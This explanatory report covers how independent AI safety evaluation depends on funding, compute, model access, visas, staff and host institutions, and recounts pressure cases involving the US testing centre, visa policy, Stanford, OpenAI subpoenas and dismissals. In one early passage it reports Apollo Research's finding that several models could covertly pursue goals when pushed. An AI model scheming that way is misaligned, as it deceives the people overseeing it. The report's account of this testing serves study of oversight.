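# Keeping independent AI safety research alive under political or funding pressure

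## What independent AI safety research depends on

Independent AI safety research is the testing and criticism of AI models by people who do not work for the companies that build them. These developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many safety tests themselves and publish some of the results. Outside readers have little way of knowing what a developer left out, and a company about to sell a product has reasons to judge it favorably. Independent research is meant to fill that gap, but it relies mostly on resources that others control and can withdraw, sometimes within a day: donors' money, access to developers' models, university buildings, and government permission for foreign researchers to stay in the country.

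### What outside researchers do, and who they are

Much of the work is testing. An evaluator, meaning a person or organisation that tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims, gives a model tasks and records what it can do and what it tries to do. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a typical case from December 2024, when the organisation tested six leading models for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal. Several were capable of this when the testers pushed them hard towards a goal. Some testing now covers models that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR, a nonprofit, access to its most capable internal models.

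Evaluators also review the safety reports that developers write about themselves. In May 2026, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), which covers the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger from models that automate AI research. The work resembled peer review, but METR says the reviewers also drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

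Research on harms studies what happens once people use a system, so the user, rather than the developer, may have the missing evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside contractor for data about its algorithmic system and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records.

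Public criticism needs the least equipment. For example, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) used public documents to trace the staff and money that link AI companies, charities and evaluators.

University researchers do all of these kinds of work, alongside specialist organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Commercial firms have begun to join them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture beside METR. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including Kenya and the United States.

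Safety researchers employed by AI developers see more than any outsider, and independent researchers rely on their findings. For example, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic, and Transluce's first assessment inside OpenAI covers OpenAI's own alignment tests. But developers decide what their safety researchers work on and publish. If pressure silences those researchers, outside evaluators lose both colleagues and material to evaluate.

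### What makes an evaluation independent

An evaluator can work outside a company and still not be independent of it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. This freedom depends on the operational capability to run and repeat tests and the institutional continuity to keep assessing over time. The paper treats all three as necessary.

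Freedom to publish, the means to test models, and continuity can each exist without the others. Bak-Coleman can publish what he likes about evaluators' funding on his blog, but he has no way to test an unreleased model there. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes six weeks of privileged access, with OpenAI paying for the compute (the processors and processing time that AI models need). Transluce's staff will be able to run tests that almost nobody outside can run, but they may not publish results about internal-only models. The access ends after six weeks, though both sides intend a larger assessment in 2027. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, on the public record, no dedicated compute.

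Bak-Coleman would include the appearance of independence in the definition. Under a test he borrows from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, an evaluator fails if a reasonable outsider who knew all the connections would trust its assessment materially less. An evaluator could fail this test even after passing every test of actual influence. This matters under political pressure because an opponent who wants to cut a grant needs only a plausible claim of bias.

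### The six supports

When independent AI safety research loses funding, the work usually stops over months rather than at once. A donor can decline to renew or a government can cancel a grant, but cash already in the bank still pays salaries. METR runs on donations and lists many foundations, pooled funds and individuals as funders, along with the UK's AI Security Institute. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. The risk is greatest where one funder dominates. Epoch AI's *Funders*, the donor list of a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, records $22.7 million of general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

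People disagree about whether philanthropic money is independent. Adan and colleagues count a grant as a resource that the evaluator controls while the grant lasts, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. Bak-Coleman objects that some of the billionaires behind the charities also invest in AI companies. Both can be right, because a grant may leave the evaluator free this year while the hope of renewal influences what the evaluator does next.

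Compute often comes free from the companies whose models are being tested. METR uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers meter the use of their models). MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, received access to OpenAI products worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026, according to its *Financial Transparency* page. Free tokens are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own position that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. A provider can cancel credits or let them lapse, and test runs stop when the credits run out unless the evaluator has cash to buy more. Epoch AI has a separate $600,000 compute budget from Coefficient Giving, so a donor decides whether to fund that compute instead of a provider.

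Access to models is harder to replace. Anyone with a paid account can send inputs to a released model and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. Anyone with enough hardware can study an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models and training records, and it can withdraw that access at any time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is the access that matters, because tests of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. In its work inside OpenAI, Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the narrower scope of Apollo's own pilot at OpenAI might prevent Apollo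 from reaching a definite finding.

Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. The law has started to change this. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits. It would then be illegal for them to refuse all outside access there, though a developer might still avoid a particular evaluator.

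Legal status depends on several permissions, some controlled by developers and others by governments. A developer can close the account of a researcher whose tests break its terms of service, or threaten to sue, which can delay publication long before any court rules. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or cut off researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. Governments control charitable status and visas. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, a common route for foreign researchers, has generally had up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A visa problem can therefore force a researcher to stop work within weeks, even if the project still has funding.

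Independent evaluation organizations depend on staff whom AI developers also want to hire. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR needs people who might otherwise work for the developers, and that "skyrocketing comp" at those companies makes its hiring depend on fundraising. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a heavy overlap between it and developers' staff. A developer can therefore weaken an evaluation organization by making good job offers, even without hostile intent.

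Finally, independent research depends on a host institution, which gives a researcher or group a legal home, an employer and facilities. The host may be a university or a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and contracts for a project with no legal body of its own. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did this for MATS before MATS incorporated. Even an organisation with its own legal body may rely on another organisation for its building. METR, for example, disclosed that it worked out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Losing a building would cause an evaluator some disruption, but losing a fiscal sponsor can halt all of a project's work on the day the agreement ends, because the sponsor holds the bank account and the payroll.

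### An invented evaluator

The table below uses a fictional evaluator, with figures invented to show the timing. The evaluator has twelve staff, spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month, and has $1 million in reserve. One foundation provides 70% of its income. A developer gives it cloud credits worth $400,000 a year and, under a separate agreement, access to unreleased models. Three staff are on visas, and one of them maintains the test software. A fiscal sponsor employs everyone. In each row of the table, the evaluator loses one of its six supports and keeps the other five.

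| Support lost | After one month | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: the foundation stops paying | No visible change; the reserve covers the gap | The reserve has just run out; layoffs begin | Three or four people remain, finishing old reports |
| Compute: the developer ends the credits | Large test runs are on hold while the evaluator opens a paid account | Tests run again; the reserve is down by about $170,000 | The reserve is down by about $370,000, or one or two posts have gone |
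| Model access: the developer closes its unreleased models | Pre-release testing has been dead since the first day | Tests cover released models only, so results come too late to affect a release | Staff knowledge of the developer's internal systems is out of date |
| Legal and immigration status: three staff lose the right to work | All three are still in post, but busy with lawyers and applications | They have left or work from abroad; nobody maintains the test software | Local hires have rebuilt the software, or that line of testing has ended |
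| Staff: a developer hires three senior researchers | Notice periods end and the current assessment stalls | One replacement has arrived; the team runs simpler tests | The team is back to twelve, with less experience and a higher wage bill |
| Host institution: the sponsor leaves at 30 days' notice | Payroll and contracts end; all work stops | A new legal body exists, but funders and the developer are still signing new agreements | Work has restarted with whoever could afford to wait |

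In the first row, the evaluator loses the foundation's money. It then earns $75,000 a month and spends $250,000, a shortfall of $175,000 that uses up its $1 million reserve in a little under six months. The same reserve could replace the credits for two and a half years, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a visa. Losing funding is the slowest of the six losses, so an evaluator that prepares only for a funding cut is unprepared for the five faster ones.

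Real losses may also arrive together. The developer in the example could end the credits and the access in one email. If the sponsor left, the three staff on visas would lose their employer, and with a 60-day limit they could not wait six months for a new one. If the foundation's wealth were in the developer's shares and the share price collapsed, both the grant and the credits could be reduced in the same quarter. An event that removes several supports at once is a common shock. Having many donors offers little protection if their fortunes all depend on the same thing.

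### The comparison with the 1930s

In April 1933 the new German government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Under this one law, many professors lost their salary, laboratory and institution at the same time. In a well-documented effort to keep researchers working, organisations in Britain, the United States and elsewhere gave temporary rescue grants that let threatened scholars work at a host institution while they looked for a lasting post.

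The people who ran those schemes had to find funds, a willing host and a visa for the same person at roughly the same time. A displaced evaluator would face a similar problem. The organizers also left archives, and enough time has passed for historians and economists to follow whole careers. No comparable record exists for AI evaluation, where the evaluators' pilots inside OpenAI date from November 2026.

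Those scholars faced much higher stakes, though. Many lost their livelihoods, and Jewish scholars who could not get out were later deported and murdered. Most AI researchers who lose a grant or a post can find well-paid work in industry, often with the companies they used to test, so the loss usually threatens independent research rather than the researchers themselves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

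Rescuing independent AI safety research would take more than finding its researchers new jobs. A mathematician who found a professorship abroad in 1934 could continue much the same work, so rescuing scholars did much to preserve their research. An AI evaluator who takes a job at a developer is safe and may do valuable work there, but one fewer person is then checking that developer from outside. Moving abroad may not preserve that outside scrutiny either, because an access agreement normally belongs to the organisation that signed it, not to its employees. A rescue scheme that measured success by the number of researchers placed in new jobs, as would be natural, could therefore appear to succeed while outside evaluation disappeared.

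The older case fits some researchers better than others. A researcher faces personal danger if their visa runs out and they would have to return to a country that jails critics. A social scientist who studies harms to welfare claimants probably gets fewer offers from developers than an engineer who builds capability tests.

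## Recorded cases of pressure from governments, campaigns and companies

Since 2024, pressure on AI safety research has affected one organisation or a handful of people at a time, through hiring decisions, visa rules, subpoenas and accusations of bias. No recorded case in AI safety resembles the German law of 1933, which removed a whole class of scholars from their posts at once. Nearly all of the documented cases are American. In most of them, the accused party has an explanation unrelated to silencing anyone, and some of those explanations are plausible.

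### The US government's testing centre

The longest record of pressure concerns the US government's AI safety institute, a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. As a government body, the institute can't be independent of the government, but it can test models before their release, which few outsiders can do, and other evaluators can build on whatever methods and results it publishes.

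The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded in November 2023, has had three names in three years. *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (Axios, 2025) reported that early in 2025 it narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted him complaining about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, around the time of a White House executive order on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the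 vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them on that occasion.

The centre's new name proves little by itself, and its testing continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported an expansion of the centre's agreements with developers in May. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include both testing for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second duty gives the centre a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use.

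In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, then replaced him within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, gives the department's version, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when it chose someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different direction. The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, and the department gave no motive for replacing him.

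His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned on July 20, after three months. Quartz (2026) noted that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but in its April statement to Mitchell, the department called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no temporary term. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August citing reports that the White House had ousted both men. The evidence is weaker for Fall, and elsewhere in the letter Khanna describes his departure as a resignation. In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November the centre still had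 only an acting director, who also runs NIST.

The most direct interference with the centre's work came in June 2026. Administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, signed on June 2, set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models and gave the National Security Agency a large role in it. Some secrecy is reasonable because detailed accounts of how well a model breaks into computers would also interest criminals.

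The objections came from both parties. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026), who supports the security agency's role, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers and that the centre's public tests of Chinese models had steered American businesses away from insecure products. Khanna also complained about omissions, citing reports that the centre's latest evaluations no longer included findings on Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had called for the centre to check for these and to publish the results where appropriate.

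The centre has published some work since the reported June order, although the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke wrote in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, five weeks after the reported order. The agency's NIST news list also shows a joint assessment with the UK's institute, an entry on the next GLM model, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. The list shows no assessments of American models after June. It has few from before June either, and its entry on a joint pre-deployment test with Britain dates from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The June order therefore stopped a kind of report that had already become rare, but this still matters because American developers build the models that the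 centre has privileged access to.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick himself had invited the adviser and the director to co-manage the centre. On November 8, Burke reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Her sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. Critics told her they feared the White House might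 alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Her story gives no example of an altered finding, and the White House did not answer her specific questions.

Others argued that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is plausible. The government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the outcome. The president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision among themselves. Test results might have more influence if the people who ran the tests worked closer to the president.

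The hope of more money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget. Burke puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and the British institute's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. A House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most a procedural rule allows, and write its duties into law. Presidential support can end after one bad news story, and it can't protect the centre from a hostile administration as legal duties would.

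The centre has therefore kept its funding and its access to models, but it has lost leaders, part of its freedom to publish, and some of the protection of its host institution, NIST, whose reputation depends on keeping its technical work apart from politics. This indirectly affects outside evaluators, who have fewer official results to check their own against and less chance that a government body will confirm a finding that a developer disputes.

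### Visas for technology researchers

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a visa ban on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans", according to Nate Raymond's Reuters report from when the policy came before a judge. In December news outlets reported that the State Department had told consular officers how to screen applicants under the policy, according to Poynter (2026). The same month the department barred five Europeans. Particle News names two of them, Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, who lead groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation.

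The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study technology companies without taking their money, sued on March 9, 2026. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* sets out its claim that the government was punishing noncitizens for their perceived views, through visa refusals, detention and deportation, and so discouraging lawful speech. The government replied that it was acting against people who help foreign governments censor Americans. It also argued that the coalition had suffered no injury and so had no right to sue, according to Law360's *COALITION FOR INDEPENDENT TECHNOLOGY RESEARCH v. RUBIO et al* (2026). At a hearing in May, the two sides disagreed over whether the five Europeans had worked for foreign governments. The coalition said they had not and that the government had singled them out for their viewpoint,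 PolitiFact reported.

In *CITR v Rubio* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg granted a preliminary injunction that stops the department from enforcing the policy until the case ends. The government had one good argument from the policy's text, which authorises only investigations and does not require visa refusals or deportations, as Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) explains. But Boasberg also looked at how the department had used the policy. In his opinion, dated July 14, he wrote that the department had invoked it to bar people from the country or seek their removal, including leaders of the coalition's member organisations.

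That ruling is the latest, and it is temporary. In a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute the same day, the coalition's lawyers said the case was not over. In late October the coalition still listed the ruling among its interim victories.

None of the five Europeans tests AI models, but the coalition says the policy grew to cover people who work in "compliance" and "trust and safety". AI companies have departments with those names, and some of the coalition's members study harms from AI. A foreign researcher who documents how a chatbot spreads election rumours is doing work close to what the department objected to, much closer than one who measures whether a model can write malware.

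The threat here is to legal and immigration status, which courts protect slowly. The policy had been in place for about fourteen months when Boasberg suspended it, and the coalition waited 18 weeks from filing to injunction. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has a grace period of 60 days. A small organisation whose lead engineer is stuck abroad may win its case too late to test the model release it had planned to test.

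### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute see the visa policy as the latest part of a campaign that began in Trump's first term, when he and his allies started to describe research on social media platforms as censorship. The campaign's best-known target was the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose case is the closest precedent for what could happen to an AI evaluator.

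The Stanford Internet Observatory was a research group that studied how abuse and false rumours spread online. It was founded in 2019 under Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. During the 2020 election, it and the University of Washington led a partnership that tracked rumours about voting and reported some posts to the platforms, which then decided what to do with them. Republican critics argued that federal officials had used the partnership to suppress lawful speech. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers and their universities.

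Stamos stepped down that November. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research manager, Renée DiResta, and had told other staff to look for work elsewhere. Platformer put the university's legal costs from the inquiries and lawsuits in the millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure. It attributed the changes to the founding grants running out and said that work on child safety would continue under new leadership.

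Stanford's explanation and the critics' charge can both be true. Subpoenas make an expiring grant harder to renew or replace, because the host is paying lawyers, the staff are answering document requests instead of writing proposals, and new donors can see the trouble a gift would bring. Two weeks after Platformer's report, the Supreme Court threw out a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused the platforms to remove their posts. By then most of the election team had left. The observatory had lost its funding, its staff and its host's commitment, even though Stanford is one of the richest universities in the world.

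The observatory studied what citizens said about an election, so almost any finding helped one party and annoyed the other. AI evaluation is different because a measurement of how well a model finds software flaws doesn't obviously favor either party. Opponents of AI evaluators need some way to connect the two kinds of work.

### The campaign against AI evaluators

The Foundation for Freedom Online, led by the former State Department official Mike Benz, tried to make that connection in September 2026 with *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*. It argues that people who once policed speech on social media are moving into AI, where they hope to become official referees. The foundation had earlier attacked the observatory's election work.

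Part of the foundation's argument is about power and would hold whoever the evaluators were. Several proposals would require developers to embed outside evaluators. These unelected evaluators would influence which systems a company may release and, if "safe" comes to include politics, what the systems tell their users. The foundation also describes a cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise frightening incidents, philanthropies pay journalists to cover the incidents, and public fear creates demand for more evaluators. It concludes that the field is producing "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts".

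Its main example of someone who moved from speech policy to AI policy is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning or restoring Donald Trump's account, including a seven-day delay on posts, review by experts, and a requirement that readers watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing some content. People who dislike experts standing between a politician and the public will dislike these ideas, but Facebook had suspended the account altogether at the time, so a seven-day delay would have let Trump say more than he then could. As the foundation describes it, Ovadya's work on AI has been advising an OpenAI programme that gave ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation, and writing about democratic control of the technology. His case is good evidence that some people moved between the two fields, but it is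 not evidence about evaluators, since nothing in that description involves testing a model.

The foundation sums up its case against METR in two points: METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half of its money from the federal government. An opinion about immigration seems unlikely to affect a measurement of which software tasks a model can finish. If federal money made an institute partisan, RAND would lean towards whichever party held the White House, now the Republican Party. The foundation also calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, but METR assesses Anthropic's competitors too and takes no payment from AI companies.

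The foundation is closer to the truth about money. Transformer, the source for much of the detail above on the government's testing centre, discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also a major donor to Epoch AI. One donor therefore pays for both research on AI and journalism about it. Bak-Coleman and the foundation's opponents have made similar complaints. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which sued over visas, objects in its *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) that funders with close connections to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate its field and favour distant existential risks over present harms. Evaluators should take this concentration of money seriously, since groups with such different views have noticed it.

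But a shared donor shows a shared outlook on AI, not partisanship. Members of both parties have supported government testing. Budd is a Republican, as is Jay Obernolte, who drafted a bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan to authorise $100 million for the testing centre. To show partisanship, the foundation would need results that favoured one party's interests, such as harsher grades for models from companies friendly to the administration. The examples in its summary are about people's biographies and affiliations.

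Accusations may do damage even when the evidence is weak. Stanford's critics did not need to win in court to make the observatory expensive to keep. The coalition reports that philanthropic funders already worry about lawsuits and other retaliation from the Trump administration if they pay for research on disinformation or discrimination. For now, the campaign against AI evaluators threatens their reputations and, through them, their funding. An evaluator that publishes its donors and conflict-of-interest rules gives critics material to quote, but also makes their attacks easier to answer.

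### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI began sending subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to small non-profits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven recipients that autumn. The coalition's 2026 report still lists aggressive subpoenas from large AI labs among the threats to small non-profits.

The best-documented case involves Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time staff, which had worked to pass California's AI transparency law, SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, described a request for his communications with journalists, congressional offices and others about OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

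OpenAI's stated reason was a possible link to Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the company's conversion from non-profit control. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised questions about who was funding the critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Both groups denied taking Musk's money. OpenAI had a fair interest in knowing whether Musk was paying its other opponents, but it is harder to see why it needed Encode's messages about a state bill that his lawsuit did not concern. Some people inside OpenAI also had doubts, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

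The courts had little to do with the early stages, because in American federal cases a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. The recipient may object in writing, and a judge normally sees the dispute only if the sender then asks for an order to comply. Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over the documents and that OpenAI did not reply. By his account, a group of three people had to find lawyers and prepare a response to a demand that no judge had examined. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of the dispute.

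The subpoenas went to campaigners and watchdogs, not to organisations that test models. They affected the groups' legal position first and their finances soon after. Groups this small seldom have a legal department. A safe harbour for good-faith testing would not have helped them, and nobody accused Encode, for example, of breaking a model's terms of service.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

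On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, Curi (2026) reported the next day in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. The Associated Press named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

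OpenAI told the Associated Press that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak's account is the most relevant to outside evaluation because he reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

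Both accounts could be largely true. A developer has good reasons to control how details of unreleased models are shared outside the company, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to help an evaluator. But when the rule covers information meant for an evaluator, it also controls what the evaluator can learn. One would need to read the policy and the messages to judge whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or an unusually strict one.

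The loss affects outsiders too, because they depend on the employees who remain. An access agreement may promise an evaluator documents and answers, but an employee has to write the answers and mention the document that the evaluator didn't know to ask for. Employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs may answer only what they are asked, even though the terms of the agreement haven't changed.

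Curi's article also contains evidence to the contrary. Top researchers are so scarce that they have unusual power over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped move the company towards supporting state laws, including a California bill on independent audits, although a spokesperson attributed the shift to what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. The dismissals happened at a company where staff had recently been winning arguments. This could mean dissent is safer than the three cases suggest, or that management had decided dissent had gone far enough.

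### What stays off the record

These cases can't be used to estimate how often researchers come under pressure. Each one became public because somebody had a lawyer, a senator or a journalist to call, and nobody has counted the evaluators who worked undisturbed over the same years. The record is also skewed towards the United States, which has many AI organisations but also has courts that publish their opinions and officials who talk to reporters. A country without such courts and officials could put far more pressure on its researchers and have no recorded cases.

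Motive is hardest to establish when the decision was lawful anyway. The government may have rejected Collin Burns out of hostility to Anthropic. But someone without that hostility might also have hesitated to put a recent Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic's models, since evaluators' own conflict-of-interest rules treat such ties as a problem. The department never gave that reason, and its silence is consistent with either motive. The motives behind Stanford's expiring grants and Fall's supposedly temporary appointment are uncertain in the same way.

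Research that never began leaves the least evidence. A foreign graduate student who reads about the visa policy can choose a thesis on chip design instead. A foundation can drop a subject from its next call for proposals, leaving no rejected applicants to complain. The coalition's report includes some evidence of this in researchers' accounts of funders' fears, and its survey of members includes people whose troubles never made the news. But the survey could only reach people who were still in the field when it was sent.

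## What researchers report and what monitors count

Surveys of researchers are meant to measure pressure across a whole field, and so are monitors' counts of attacks on academics. One recent survey covers people whose work is close to AI evaluation, and the best-documented count covers universities, where most specialist evaluators don't work.

### The coalition's survey

On October 27, 2026, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had sued over the visa policy, published a survey of its members. The coalition reported that 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed named "Lack of Transparency from AI Developers" as a major barrier to their work, and that 55% of surveyed researchers faced a worsening environment for their personal safety.

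The coalition's announcement doesn't give the number of members surveyed or the number who replied, so the percentages could come from a few dozen answers or a few hundred. The percentages may also describe different groups, since the first covers AI researchers and the second seems to cover everyone who replied, including people who study social media.

The announcement quotes the phrase about transparency but not the question that members answered. Members who chose that phrase were naming a major barrier, not necessarily the biggest one. The coalition describes money as the pressure its members face most consistently, but gives no percentage for it. On transparency, members complained about "closed loop layers", the decision-making parts of a system that outsiders can't inspect. Governments that use such systems often don't know these parts are closed, so they can't properly audit them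 for bias. The 72% may include both this problem and the different one that METR or Apollo Research faces, which is getting access to unreleased models.

The safety figure is harder to interpret because "worsening" doesn't indicate how bad conditions are. It could describe a researcher who now gets a few abusive emails or one who now faces deportation. The coalition's first report, in 2025, had already described mounting harassment, according to TechBullion's *Global Study Flags Alarming Decline in Independent Tech Research*. Members who reported a worsening environment in the new survey may have been comparing it with a time that was already bad.

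A survey of a coalition's members can show that a problem exists and describe it in useful detail, but not how common it is among independent researchers in general. People who have had trouble with technology companies have more reason to join. The coalition's rule against taking the companies' money might also exclude an evaluator like Transluce, which has much better access than most outsiders. The survey therefore probably overstates how often developers shut out evaluators in general.

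The number of members who don't reply matters too. Suppose the coalition has 500 members, 100 reply, and 55 of those report worsening safety. The true share among all members would be 11% if none of the other 400 had the same experience, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but without a response rate readers can't tell how far to trust the 55%.

The coalition also campaigns for more access and funding, and the same web page asks for donations. These interests are a reason to ask for the questionnaire, but they don't justify dismissing the results. The transparency finding is easy to believe because Kalkar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about access. The safety finding has less support outside the coalition, although the visa policy and the subpoenas give some members good reason to worry.

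For comparison, Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026) surveyed 4,003 researchers at American universities and colleges in late 2025. It describes them as committed to their research despite working in a highly unstable environment. Its size makes it more informative about academics, but it doesn't cover METR's staff. A good survey of AI evaluators would start from a list of everyone who had published an evaluation by a certain date, including people who have since joined a developer or left the field, and ask them the same questions every year. This is practical because the field is small.

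### The dispute over present harms and long-term risks

The coalition attributes the growing influence of Silicon Valley donors to disappearing government grants and growing nervousness among other foundations. It says these donors favour research on existential risks over work on the manipulation, criminal profiling, biased decisions, disinformation and job losses that people face now. It is especially scornful of money for research on "still-mythical AI sentience".

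The announcement also suggests a motive, that these donors have little interest in questioning the dominance and incentives of commercial AI. This is plausible, since someone who owns shares in an AI company might happily pay for research on making its models safe but be less keen on research into whether the company should have so much power. However, the announcement gives no funding totals to support the claim, and the government cuts it describes are a simpler explanation.

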